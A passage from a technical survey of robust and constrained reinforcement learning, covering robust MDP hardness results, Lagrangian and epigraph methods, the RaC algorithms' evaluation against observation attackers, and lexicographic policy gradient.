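and find the solutions for every weight $\omega$ between 0 and 1. They assume known transitions and rewards that satisfy a separate list of linear inequalities in each state.

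The method works with the occupancy measure, which satisfies linear constraints and in which the nominal return is linear. The worst-case return is a minimum over rewards, but linear programming duality turns it into a maximum over extra variables, which leaves one linear program for each $\omega$. The algorithm solves this program for $\omega=0$ and then follows the solution from corner to corner of the feasible region as $\omega$ rises. It finishes after finitely many moves. The number of moves can be exponential in the worst case, although Xu and Mannor report that the method works well in practice.

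This also solves the problem of weights that yield no compromise. At the weight where the solution switches between two neighbouring corners, both corners are optimal, and so is any average of their occupancy measures. A designer can therefore pick the policy whose nominal return is exactly $J^*-\varepsilon$, and no policy with at least that nominal return has a higher worst-case return.

In their example, an operator decides at each stage whether to replace a machine or keep running it at an uncertain cost. The policy with the lowest nominal cost, 16.79, has a worst-case cost of 29.28. The most robust policy has a nominal cost of 18.76, which is 12 per cent higher, and a worst-case cost of 25.68, which is 12 per cent lower. The frontier contains every compromise between these two policies.

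The approach fails when transitions are uncertain, even if the set is rectangular. Xu and Mannor give an example in which the objective is the sum of nominal and worst-case return. A run goes left or right with equal probability. In the nominal model, left leads to a reward of 10, but the adversary can divert the run to a fork. Right always leads to the fork. At the fork, the agent chooses between a safe option worth 5 and a risky one worth 8 in the nominal model and 4 in the worst case.

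| Choice at the fork | Nominal return | Worst-case return | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 7.5 | 5.0 | 12.5 |
| Always risky | 9.0 | 4.0 | 13.0 |
| Safe after left, risky after right | 9.0 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

An agent that reaches the fork from the left should play safe. It would never have arrived that way in the nominal model, so its choice affects only the worst-case return. If it arrives from the right, its choice affects both returns, and the risky option gives the higher sum of the two. The best action therefore depends on how the agent reached the fork, even though the state is fully visible. Dynamic programming fails because the objective averages over two models that assign different probabilities to the same history. Xu and Mannor conclude that the problem is intractable in general.

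### Never doing worse than a baseline

A designer who already has a working policy may care less about the absolute worst case than about not making things worse. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh proposed a method for this in 2016, known as safe policy improvement. For a baseline policy $\pi_B$, it solves

$$\max_\pi\min_{(P,r)\in\mathcal U}\big[J_{P,r}(\pi)-J_{P,r}(\pi_B)\big].$$

Choosing $\pi=\pi_B$ makes the difference zero in every model, so the maximum is never negative. The chosen policy is therefore at least as good as the baseline in every model in the set. If the set contains the true model with 95 per cent probability, the guarantee holds with the same probability.

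A designer could instead require the new policy's worst-case return to exceed the baseline's nominal return, but this test would reject some improvements. Suppose both policies first cross an area where the reward is 5 in the nominal model but could be anything from 0 to 10. After that area, the baseline earns 5 more and the new policy earns 6 more. The new policy's worst-case return is 6, below the baseline's nominal return of 10, so it fails the test even though it is better by 1 in every model. The method can thus improve the policy where the model is accurate and keep the baseline's behaviour elsewhere.

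Petrik and colleagues show that the exact problem is NP-hard and give an approximate algorithm. The guarantee is relative to the baseline, so if the baseline is far from optimal, the new policy may be too. If the baseline is the nominal optimum and the set includes the nominal model, the new policy cannot have a lower nominal return than the baseline, which corresponds to a tolerance of zero.

### Convergence of robust policy gradient

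Gradient domination, the property behind the strongest guarantees for ordinary policy gradient, carries over to worst-case return. Let $(P,r)$ be the worst model for the current policy $\pi$, and let $\pi_R$ have the highest worst-case return. The worst-case return of $\pi_R$ cannot exceed its return in this particular model, so

$$J_{\mathcal U}(\pi_R)-J_{\mathcal U}(\pi)\;\le\;J_{P,r}(\pi_R)-J_{P,r}(\pi).$$

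The right-hand side compares two policies in one ordinary MDP, so the inequality of Agarwal and colleagues applies, with the coverage constant $D$ calculated for $\pi_R$'s state visits in that model. A tabular policy that no small change can improve in its worst model therefore has the highest possible worst-case return. If several models are tied for worst, the worst-case return has a kink where it has no gradient, so the full proofs need more than this argument.

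The remaining difficulty is finding the worst model. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives closed-form solutions for certain rectangular sets. For rectangular sets in general, it cites earlier work proving that robust policy gradient comes within $\zeta$ of the highest worst-case return in $O(\zeta^{-4})$ iterations, as long as the search for the worst model becomes more accurate with each iteration. Halving $\zeta$ multiplies this bound by 16.

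*Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) obtains a much faster rate for problems in continuous time. Its algorithm also searches for the worst model between policy updates. Under an additional condition on the learning rate, it needs $O(\log(1/\zeta))$ iterations and $O(\log^2(1/\zeta))$ gradient evaluations, so halving the error $\zeta$ adds only a fixed number of iterations. A separate analysis bounds the average regret when the gradients are estimated.

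When other returns are also constrained, *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) proves a rate of $O(\zeta^{-2})$, but only up to an error that does not shrink with more iterations. This error contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 for $\gamma=0.99$, and the error is low only when the uncertainty set is small.

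Less is known about uncertainty sets that are not rectangular. *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds random noise to gradient steps on the model and proves that, even for these sets, the search converges in expectation to the worst model for a given policy. This is consistent with the hardness results, because the search may take exponentially long to converge.

All of these rates concern worst-case return. The final policy's nominal return can still fall short of $J^*$ by as much as the robustness gap of the ordinary optimum, as it can at an exact equilibrium in adversarial training.

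Robustness need not require many more samples. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) assumes a procedure that estimates a policy's worst-case return to within $\zeta$, and notes that $O(1/\zeta^2)$ samples are enough for common uncertainty sets in which the worst case is chosen independently for each state and action. Estimating nominal return by averaging ordinary runs requires the same power of $1/\zeta$. The other factors in the sample count depend on the shape of the set. Shi, Li and colleagues showed in 2023 that when total variation distance defines the set, learning a robust policy never needs more samples in the worst case than learning an ordinary one. When the chi-squared divergence defines it, learning a robust policy can need far more.

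## Robustness as a constraint with an adjusted weight

With a fixed penalty weight, the designer has to guess how much robustness the weight will produce, and some compromises are out of reach at any weight. The alternative is to state the required robustness directly. If $F(\pi)$ measures a policy's fragility, for example by its robustness gap, the problem becomes

$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad F(\pi)\le\kappa.$$

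The usual way to solve it is to combine the return and the constraint in one function, the Lagrangian:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\big(F(\pi)-\kappa\big),\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\nu\,(F(\pi)-\kappa)\big).$$

Training alternates between changing the policy to increase $\mathcal{L}$ and updating the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ with step size $\nu$. The multiplier rises while the policy is too fragile and falls while it is robust enough. For any fixed $\lambda$, maximising $\mathcal{L}$ is the same as maximising the return minus a penalty of weight $\lambda$, so the constrained and penalty methods differ only in how they set the weight.

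### The compromise that a fixed weight skips

In the two-state example with a safe action, a designer with a tolerance of 0.2 wants $p=0.5$, which no fixed weight selects. Limiting the total variation distance, which equals $p$, to at most 0.5 has exactly this solution. With the nominal return of $0.6+0.4p$, the Lagrangian is

$$0.6+0.4p-\lambda(p-0.5)=0.8-(\lambda-0.4)(p-0.5).$$

The correct multiplier is 0.4, but at 0.4 every $p$ gives the same value, so knowing the multiplier does not identify the policy. Suppose training finds the best policy for each $\lambda$ before updating $\lambda$, with $\nu=0.02$. The best $p$ is 1 when $\lambda$ is below 0.4 and 0 when it is above. The multiplier rises by 0.01 per round until it passes 0.4, then moves up and down around that value while $p$ jumps between 0 and 1. Small gradient steps do not solve the problem, because apart from a constant and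 a sign, this Lagrangian is the $xy$ game from the section on adversarial training, where simultaneous steps spiral outwards and alternating steps circle the solution.

Averaging helps, since the mean of $p$ over many rounds is 0.5. In problems with many steps, the designer can store the policies from training and draw one at random before each run. This mixture's nominal return is the average of the stored policies' nominal returns, and its worst-case return is at least the average of their worst-case returns.

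Squaring the distance removes the jump for a fixed weight and also stops the oscillation. With the constraint $p^2\le0.25$ and small enough steps near the solution, the multiplier converges to 0.4 and the policy to $p=0.5$. The designer does not need to know the frontier in advance.

### When the Lagrangian loses nothing

For each $\lambda$, the maximum of the Lagrangian over policies is an upper bound on the best return under the constraint, because the penalty term never lowers the value of a policy that satisfies the constraint. The lowest of these bounds is the dual value, and the duality gap is the difference between the dual value and the constrained optimum. In the two-state example, the maximum is $1-0.5\lambda$ for $\lambda$ up to 0.4 and $0.6+0.5\lambda$ above that. Its lowest value is 0.8, which equals the constrained optimum, so the gap is zero.

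*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the constrained problem and its dual have the same optimal value for a large class of problems, although the return is not concave in the policy. Each constraint must set a minimum for another discounted return, such as the return from a reward for staying in a safe region. The rewards must be bounded, and at least one policy must satisfy every constraint by some margin (Slater's condition).

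The proof uses the occupancy measure, which gives the frequency of each state–action pair under a policy. For any two policies, a third policy exists whose frequencies are the average of theirs, so its returns are the average of their returns. The best return is therefore a concave function of the required levels. The graph of this function can still contain straight segments, which is why the multiplier oscillates in the two-state example even though the duality gap is zero.

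Paternain and colleagues extend the result approximately to neural networks. If a network can match any policy's action probabilities to within a total difference of $u$ in every state, its frequencies differ from that policy's by at most $u/(1-\gamma)$ in total. For $\gamma=0.99$ and $u=0.001$ this is 0.1. But the theorem compares the best achievable values, and training still has to find the policy that maximises the Lagrangian. With an ordinary constraint and a fixed multiplier, finding that policy means solving an ordinary MDP whose reward is a weighted sum, so gradient domination applies to tabular policies, but not to neural networks.

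*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) builds on the same theorem and addresses a remaining problem, which is that knowing the right multiplier may not be enough to find the right policy. It includes the current multiplier in the state, so the policy can change its behaviour as the multiplier changes. The multiplier's oscillation then helps satisfy the constraint on average.

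### Why worst-case constraints are different

The theorem does not cover worst-case constraints, because the most damaging disturbance depends on the policy. The proof still works if only the rewards are uncertain, since the worst-case return is then the minimum of linear functions of the same frequencies, which is concave. It does not work if the transitions are uncertain, because each possible model gives the policy different frequencies, and a policy that reproduces the average frequencies of two others in one model generally does not do so in another. Altered observations cause the same problem, because the policy that operates under attack visits states with different frequencies from the original.

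*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* gives an example with two states and a discount factor of $\gamma=0.5$. The agent starts at home, where it earns a main reward of 1 per step and can stay or try to leave. An attempt to leave succeeds with an uncertain probability between 0.25 and 0.75. If it succeeds, the agent returns home one step later. Each step away earns a second reward of 1 and no main reward. The constraint applies to the worst-case return from the second reward.

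The published gap of 21/22 is for a required level of 1, which is infeasible because no policy can guarantee more than 2/9. A required level of 0.1 is feasible and still gives a gap. The last column of the table shows the main return plus 27/11 times the second return, where 27/11 is the best multiplier.

| Policy | Worst-case main return | Worst-case second return | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
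| Always stay | 2.000 | 0.000 | 2.000 |
| Try to leave with probability 0.42 | 1.727 | 0.100 | 1.973 |
| Always try to leave | 1.455 | 0.222 | 2.000 |
| Draw one of the two extremes before each run | 1.755 | 0.100 | 2.000 |

The main return is lowest when leaving succeeds often, and the second return is lowest when it rarely succeeds. The best stationary policy that meets the constraint tries to leave with probability 0.42. No multiplier selects this policy, because for every multiplier either always staying or always trying to leave has a higher weighted sum. The dual value is 1.755, which leaves a duality gap of 0.027. A mixture that always stays in 55 per cent of runs and always tries to leave in the rest reaches the dual value. In an ordinary MDP, a single stationary policy could reproduce the mixture's returns, but here it would have to do so in both worst-case models at once.

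### Robust constrained MDPs after the epigraph method

A robust constrained MDP is a problem whose constraints must hold in the worst case over a set of models. Training may fail to maximise the Lagrangian of such a problem even if the correct multiplier is known. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two possible models, where one is the worst case for the objective and the other is the worst case for the constraint. At one policy, the gradients of the two terms cancel and every nearby policy has a lower Lagrangian, yet the Lagrangian there is at least $3\gamma/(16(1-\gamma))$ below its maximum. For $\gamma=0.99$ this gap is at least 18.6, while a single return can reach 100.

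The epigraph method avoids adding the gradients of the return and the constraints. It looks for the highest $y$ for which some policy meets the constraints and has a worst-case return of at least $y$. For each candidate $y$, the algorithm works on whichever requirement the policy currently fails by the most, then adjusts $y$ by bisection. The original paper claimed that this finds a policy within $\zeta$ of the optimum after about $\zeta^{-4}$ evaluations of worst-case return, ignoring logarithmic factors.

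This guarantee is false, as an erratum to the paper now states. The proof assumed that if several gradients are each nonzero, their average is too. But −1 and 1 average to zero, so training can stop where two models are tied for worst and require opposite changes.

Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, show that the failure occurs even without constraints. Their example has three states, two actions and two possible models, with $\gamma=0.9$. Always choosing the second action is a strict local minimum with a worst-case cost of 0.505, although always choosing the first has a cost of only 0.1. If training starts at the worse policy and takes small steps of size $\nu$, no action probability ever moves by more than $3\nu$.

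No other algorithm can solve the problem efficiently in general, unless P = NP. The 2026 paper proves that for a finite set of transition models and $\gamma=0.99$, finding a policy within 48 of the optimum is NP-hard, although no cost exceeds 100. In a robust constrained MDP, just deciding whether any policy meets all the constraints is NP-hard, even when the adversary chooses transitions independently for each state and action. Dynamic programming can decide this for a single constraint, so the difficulty comes from having to meet several at once.

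For problems without separate constraints, Kitamura and colleagues recover the $\zeta^{-4}$ rate if every policy has only one worst-case transition model, or if every policy has a worst-case model that gives the highest cost for every action at once. The second condition covers sets in which the adversary chooses independently for each state and action. If the choices are independent only between states, it is not known whether this gradient method converges globally, so the $\zeta^{-4}$ rate given in the previous section may not hold for all rectangular sets. The proven bound also contains a factor of $(1-\gamma)^{-18}$, which is $10^{36}$ for $\gamma=0.99$.

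Several methods try to solve robust constrained MDPs without a multiplier. When a constrained return falls too low, *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization* raises it. Otherwise, the method works on the main return and keeps the best acceptable policy found so far. As the previous section explained, some error remains however long it trains. This error also affects the constraints, so the output may violate them by a similar amount. A public review discussion revealed that an earlier version of the proof omitted this error. The guarantee is compatible with the hardness result because the error does not vanish.

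*Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* notes that robust value iteration cannot solve the Lagrangian even for a fixed multiplier, and gives bounds for a different method. Unless P = NP, a polynomial bound for problems of this kind would need assumptions that exclude the hard cases. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) studies the average cost per step, which the hardness theorem for discounted costs does not directly address. It also criticises the epigraph method's bisection search because it needs many samples and can fail when estimates are noisy.

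### RaC and its three constraints

Andam and colleagues use the multiplier for robustness to altered observations. Their RaC ("Robustness as a Constraint") methods adjust the weight that SA-Reg, RADIAL and WocaR-RL keep fixed. Each update from the current policy $\pi_k$ is meant to maximise nominal return subject to a robustness constraint and a limit on how far the policy may move.

RaC-Mono requires that the worst-case return never falls, so $J_b(\pi)\ge J_b(\pi_k)$. The result depends on the starting policy. In the two-state example, a policy that starts at $p=1$ has a worst-case return of zero and may stay there. If training starts at $p=0$, the constraint prevents $p$ from ever rising.

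RaC-SA and RaC-Radial instead limit the robustness gap to a fraction $\phi$ of the current nominal return:

$$J(\pi)-J_b(\pi)\le\kappa,\qquad \kappa=\phi\,|J(\pi_k)|.$$

With $\phi=0.5$, repeated updates in the two-state example could reach $p=0.375$, where the nominal return is 0.75 and the worst-case return is half that. But this constraint, like any limit on the robustness gap, sets no minimum for nominal return.

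The algorithm cannot calculate worst-case return exactly, so each method replaces it with a bound that it can estimate from the current batch. RaC-SA uses the corrected SA-Reg bound:

$$C(\pi)=\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k}}\big[\mathrm{TV}_b(s)\big]+2\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k}}\big[D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi,\pi_k)\big],\qquad \alpha=\frac{2r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Keeping $C(\pi)$ below $\kappa$ guarantees that the robustness gap is below $\kappa$ too. RaC-Radial does the same with the bound for RADIAL. RaC-Mono uses a lower bound on the change in worst-case return:

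$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k}}\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A_b^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]-\alpha_b\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k}}\big[\mathrm{TV}_b(s)\big]-\gamma\alpha_b\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k}}\big[D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi,\pi_k)\big].$$

Here $A_b^{\pi_k}$ is the advantage under attack and $\alpha_b=2\max|A_b^{\pi_k}|/(1-\gamma)^2$. If this expression is at least zero, the worst-case return has not fallen. Leaving the policy unchanged satisfies the true constraint but usually fails this test. The actual change in worst-case return is then zero, and the expression can't exceed that and is usually negative.

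All these bounds are strict. Since $|J(\pi_k)|$ is at most $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, RaC-SA can satisfy its limit only if the average of $\mathrm{TV}_b$ is at most $\phi(1-\gamma)/2$, which is 0.001 for $\phi=0.2$ and $\gamma=0.99$.

### The algorithm that ran

The implementation departs from the theory in several ways, including omitting the terms that measure the distance between successive policies and relying on PPO's clipping to keep that distance small. Andam and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much this omission could weaken each constraint. In the table, $\bar D$ is the average total variation distance between $\pi_{k+1}$ and $\pi_k$ over the states in the batch, and $\alpha_A=2\gamma\max|A^\pi|/(1-\gamma)^2$.

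| Method | Guarantee without the omitted term |
|---|---|
| RaC-Mono | $J_b(\pi_{k+1})\ge J_b(\pi_k)-\gamma\alpha_b\bar D$ |
| RaC-SA | $J(\pi_{k+1})-J_b(\pi_{k+1})\le\kappa+2\alpha\bar D$ |
| RaC-Radial | $J(\pi_{k+1})-J_b(\pi_{k+1})\le\kappa+(\alpha+\alpha_A)\bar D$ |

The omitted term can be large even when the policy changes little, as the earlier calculation for SA-Reg shows. The guarantees also assume that the new policy satisfies the shortened constraint, which a few gradient steps on the Lagrangian do not ensure.

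The constants use the largest reward and advantage in the current batch, not the largest possible ones, so the estimated bound may be lower than the true gap. As in SA-Reg, the implementation replaces total variation distance with its KL bound, which is safe but makes the constraint stricter. For a policy that controls one motor, a limit of 0.001 allows altered observations to shift the mean action by about 0.002 standard deviations.

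Such a strict constraint could push the multiplier up indefinitely, but the implementation caps it at 1, 0.5, 0.1 or 0.05, depending on the setting. If the constraint remains violated, the multiplier stays at the cap and acts as a fixed weight. Andam and colleagues plot returns during training but not the multiplier, so it is unclear how often the multiplier stayed at its cap.

The most consequential change is to the gradients. RaC rescales the constraint gradient to the same length as the return gradient before applying the multiplier:

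$$\nabla J-\lambda\beta\nabla C,\qquad \beta=\frac{\|\nabla J\|}{\|\nabla C\|}.$$

This stops the large constants from overwhelming the return, but it also changes which policies training can reach. With exact gradients and $\lambda<1$, the penalty part of the step is shorter than the return part, so a small enough step raises nominal return, and training stops only where $\nabla J$ is zero. In the two-state example, the direction for $p$ is $0.4(1-\lambda)$, so with a cap below 1, $p$ rises to 1 regardless of the constraint. If the cap is exactly 1, $p$ may stop earlier but can never fall.

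This argument doesn't apply exactly to the actual algorithm, which uses noisy gradient estimates from small batches and an optimiser that rescales individual parameters. Noise keeps the measured length of $\nabla J$ above zero even when the average gradient is small, so the penalty keeps some influence. But the multiplier no longer has the meaning it has in the Lagrangian, and the duality theorem does not cover this update.

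### RaC under 2,328 attackers

Andam and colleagues compared eight methods on three simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each agent trained for 2 million steps with a small two-layer network. For each method and robot, they trained 2,328 attackers with different settings. Of these, 1,296 used PA-AD, 600 used SA-RL (the kind of learned adversary that ATLA trains against), and 432 used Robust SARSA, which learns the agent's action values. Earlier work had used at most a few hundred attackers per agent. Each attacker played 1,000 episodes, and the whole evaluation took about 33,000 processor-hours.

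Each table entry gives the score without attack, then the lowest score under any of the three kinds of attack. Scores are averages over the middle half of the episodes. WocaR-RL here means the worst-case value term alone.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |
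| RADIAL with SA-Reg | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |
| WocaR-RL with SA-Reg | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 / 4,670 | 2,782 / 1,157 | 4,434 / 1,603 |

On Walker2d, RaC-SA scored 6 per cent less than SA-Reg without attack but almost ten times as much under the strongest attack. On Hopper, it scored 36 per cent less than SA-Reg without attack and was also slightly less robust. A RaC method had the highest score under attack on all three robots, RaC-SA on HalfCheetah and RaC-Radial on the other two. The fixed-weight combination of WocaR-RL and SA-Reg was more consistent than RaC-Mono, which scored only about a third as much under attack on Walker2d.

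These scores describe the best agents found, not typical ones. Andam and colleagues first selected agents by their undisturbed scores, discarded those that did badly against 40 attackers, and reported the most robust of the rest. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of adjusting the weight, because RaC rescales its gradients and SA-Reg does not. Testing a fixed weight with the same rescaling would separate the two effects.

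The allowed degradation $\phi$ did not control robustness reliably. The next table gives scores under Robust SARSA attacks for three settings.

| Robot and method | 10 per cent | 20 per cent | 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, RaC-SA | 4,476 | 4,435 | 4,802 |
| HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial | 888 | 4,680 | 3,769 |
| Hopper, RaC-SA | 1,057 | 1,226 | 610 |
| Hopper, RaC-Radial | 1,396 | 1,526 | 1,151 |
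| Walker2d, RaC-SA | 4,858 | 4,564 | 1,679 |
| Walker2d, RaC-Radial | 4,849 | 4,783 | 3,599 |

A stricter limit gave the best result only on Walker2d. Andam and colleagues consider 20 per cent the most consistent setting, but for RaC-SA it was the best only on Hopper.

The agents also exceeded their limits on Walker2d and Hopper. The scores show that the RaC-SA agent in the main comparison used a limit of 10 per cent on Walker2d, where it lost 33 per cent of its undisturbed score under the strongest attack, and 20 per cent on Hopper, where it lost 53 per cent. On HalfCheetah, where the limit was 50 per cent, it lost less than 4 per cent. The scores are not an exact test of the constraint, because they are undiscounted totals for deterministic versions of the policies, whereas the constraint concerns discounted returns. Still, a designer can't read $\phi$ as the loss to expect under attack.

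RaC still requires tuning, because the designer must choose $\phi$, a learning rate for the multiplier and a cap instead of one weight. The extra training time is modest, about 19 minutes for RaC-SA compared with SA-Reg and 29 minutes for RaC-Radial compared with RADIAL and SA-Reg together.

### Average cost under an H-infinity limit

In linear control, some methods provably stay within a robustness limit throughout training and still find the global optimum. *Policy Optimization for $\mathcal{H}_2$ Linear Control with $\mathcal{H}_\infty$ Robustness Guarantee* (Zhang, Hu and Başar, 2019) studies controllers meant to have a low average cost under random noise (the $H_2$ cost) while keeping the $H_\infty$ norm below a limit. This limit protects against disturbances to the dynamics rather than false observations.

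Without the $H_\infty$ constraint, the cost grows without bound as a controller approaches instability, so a method that keeps reducing the cost also keeps the system stable. At the edge of the $H_\infty$ limit, however, the cost can remain finite, so an ordinary gradient step may cross it. Zhang, Hu and Başar prove that natural policy gradient and Gauss–Newton, which also uses curvature, stay within the limit if they start inside it and take suitable steps. They call this implicit regularisation because neither method needs a penalty or a multiplier. Hu and colleagues stress that it depends on both the problem and the algorithm.

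Both methods converge to the global optimum, although the problem is not convex. The rate is sublinear at first and at least linear close to the solution. However, the methods minimise an upper bound on the average cost rather than the average cost itself.

The one-dimensional system from the section on adversarial training shows the difference. Starting from $K=-6.6$, full Gauss–Newton steps give $-5.78$, then $-5.52$, and converge to the equilibrium controller, $-5.50$. All of these controllers meet the limit, so training could stop at any point without violating it. The controller with the lowest average cost, $K=-5.20$, also meets the limit, but the method does not select it because minimising the upper bound also rewards robustness beyond the required level.

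The nonconvexity of this problem is still a subject of research, including in *Policy Optimization of Mixed H2/H-infinity Control* (2026).

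## Lexicographic policy gradient, which puts return first and robustness second

A designer who limits fragility decides how robust the policy must be and accepts whatever return remains. The roles can also be reversed. The designer then fixes a tolerance $\varepsilon$ for the loss of nominal return, and training looks for the least fragile policy within it:

$$\min_\pi F(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi)\ge J^*-\varepsilon.$$

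A lexicographic objective orders goals the way a dictionary orders words, where later letters matter only if the earlier ones agree. Here return comes first, so robustness matters only among policies whose return is close enough to the best. Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose such a method, Lexicographically Robust Policy Gradient (LRPG), and state that it keeps the guarantees of the algorithm it builds on. LRPG can limit the loss of return relative to what that algorithm finds, but its robustness theorem does not hold in general.

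### Ranked objectives

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give the general method for any number of ranked rewards. With returns $J_1$ and $J_2$, it narrows the set of policies in two steps:

$$\Pi_1=\{\pi:\ \max J_1-J_1(\pi)\le\varepsilon_1\},\qquad \Pi_2=\{\pi\in\Pi_1:\ \max_{\Pi_1}J_2-J_2(\pi)\le\varepsilon_2\}.$$

With an ordinary constraint, the designer must choose a level for $J_1$ in advance, and that level may be impossible to reach or lower than necessary. A lexicographic method measures the best achievable level during training and sets the constraint relative to it. Skalse and colleagues recommend this when a designer wants a policy to be as safe as possible but does not know how safe it can be.

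The simpler algorithm learns a table of action values for each reward. In each state it keeps the actions whose value under the first reward is within $\xi$ of the best, and among these it picks the one with the highest value under the second. In the limit, the loss in $J_1$ is at most $\xi/(1-\gamma)$, because the agent may give up $\xi$ at every step. For $\gamma=0.99$ and $\xi=0.01$, this bound is 1.

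The algorithm converges to an exact lexicographic optimum if $\xi$ is smaller than every difference between the values of two actions in the same state. Skalse and colleagues presumably mean every nonzero difference, because the literal condition excludes ties, and the second reward matters only when actions tie. The designer does not know the smallest nonzero difference before training.

A tolerance for the whole return is harder to handle state by state. Suppose a route passes two places where the agent can gain some of the second reward by giving up 1 of the first, and the total tolerance is 1. The agent can make this trade only once, so the right choice at the second place depends on what it did at the first. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, describe the few earlier methods for lexicographic tasks as heuristics without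 guarantees, because the Bellman equation does not apply to them. That description is too broad, because the algorithm above has a convergence proof when no return may be given up.

### Several learning speeds and one multiplier

The policy gradient version works on the whole return. For two objectives $K_1$ and $K_2$, the updates are

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\beta_1\nabla K_1+\beta_2\big(\nabla K_2+\lambda\nabla K_1\big),\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\hat k_1-\varepsilon-K_1)\big).$$

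The algorithm updates $\hat k_1$, its estimate of the first objective's value, until that objective has converged. The multiplier $\lambda$ then rises whenever $K_1$ falls more than $\varepsilon$ below $\hat k_1$.

Skalse and colleagues solve the two problems at the same time, with step sizes that shrink at different rates. Solving them one after the other would also work, but they expect it to be slower. The critic learns fastest, followed by the policy's steps on the first objective (size $\beta_1$) and then its steps on the second (size $\beta_2$). The multiplier that protects the first objective changes most slowly. The ratio $\beta_2/\beta_1$ must approach zero. With $\beta_1=t^{-0.6}$ and $\beta_2=t^{-0.8}$, for example, $\beta_1$ is about 16 times as large as $\beta_2$ after a million updates. The tolerance also shrinks to zero.

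Their convergence theorem says that the method inherits the guarantee of the algorithm it extends. If that algorithm reaches a local or global optimum with one objective, the lexicographic version reaches a local or global lexicographic optimum, up to an error from what the networks cannot represent. The theorem assumes that:

- rewards are bounded and the policy is twice differentiable in its parameters;
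- the critic converges when the policy stands still;
- all the objectives have the same form.

Two corollaries apply it to specific algorithms. The guarantee for advantage actor–critic (A2C), a basic policy gradient method with a critic, is local and requires a critic that is linear in its features. The guarantee for a form of PPO that uses a KL penalty instead of clipping is global, but it requires two-layer networks and a critic that can represent every true action value. The remaining error goes to zero as the networks' width goes to infinity.

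Two steps in the proof are doubtful. One is that the first objective must be invex, meaning that every stationary point is a global optimum, because gradient ascent converges. But gradient descent on $(x^2-1)^2$ reaches a global minimum from almost every starting point, even though $x=0$ is a stationary point and not a minimum. The other is that a linear combination of invex functions is invex, which is false in general, as the section on penalties showed.

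When the ranked objectives are returns, the conclusion can often still be proved. If all the rewards have the same discount factor, $J_2+\lambda J_1$ is the return for the reward $r_2+\lambda r_1$, so a theorem showing that the base algorithm can maximise any return also applies to this combination. This argument fails if the discount factors differ, which Skalse and colleagues allow, or if one of the objectives is not a return.

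Skalse and colleagues found that learning time grew more slowly than the number of rewards on random MDPs with up to 512 states. They also ranked safety above performance in three environments and compared the results with constrained methods. In a grid world with unsafe squares, the two lexicographic policy gradient methods were about as safe as two of the constrained methods and earned the most reward, while the lexicographic Q-network was safest but earned no reward. In a simulated road junction, every method crashed about as often as a random driver, yet the agents still improved on the second objective. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully. It also shows that the lexicographic method uses the level it reaches on the first objective as the reference for the second, however poor that level is.

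### Noise as an averaging operator

LRPG applies the lexicographic approach to observation noise. If we write the policy $\pi$ as a matrix with a row for each state and a column for each action, the disturbed policy $\pi_T$ is the product $T\pi$, where $T$ is the matrix of noise kernel probabilities. Each row of $T\pi$ is a weighted average of the rows of $\pi$. A policy is a fixed point of the noise if this averaging leaves it unchanged.

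Jarne Ornia and colleagues compare $\pi$ with $\pi_T$ through what they call the noise disadvantage,

$$D^\pi(s,T)=V^\pi(s)-\sum_a\pi_T(a|s)\,Q^\pi(s,a),$$

which is the loss from acting on one noisy observation in state $s$ and following the original policy afterwards. They call a policy maximally robust if its robustness regret $\rho(\pi,T)$ is at most zero, and prove that

$$\text{constant}\ \subseteq\ \text{fixed points of }T\ \subseteq\ \text{zero noise disadvantage}\ \subseteq\ \text{maximally robust}.$$

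A constant policy, which has the same action probabilities in every state, is a fixed point because an average of identical rows is the same row. The noise disadvantage of a fixed point is zero because $\pi_T=\pi$ and the average of $Q^\pi$ over the policy's own actions is $V^\pi$. The last inclusion holds because the robustness regret, as noted in the first section, is the average noise disadvantage over the states that the disturbed policy visits, divided by $1-\gamma$.

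Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove it differently, by showing that the largest difference between the values of $\pi$ and $\pi_T$ in any state is at most $\gamma$ times itself and so must be zero.

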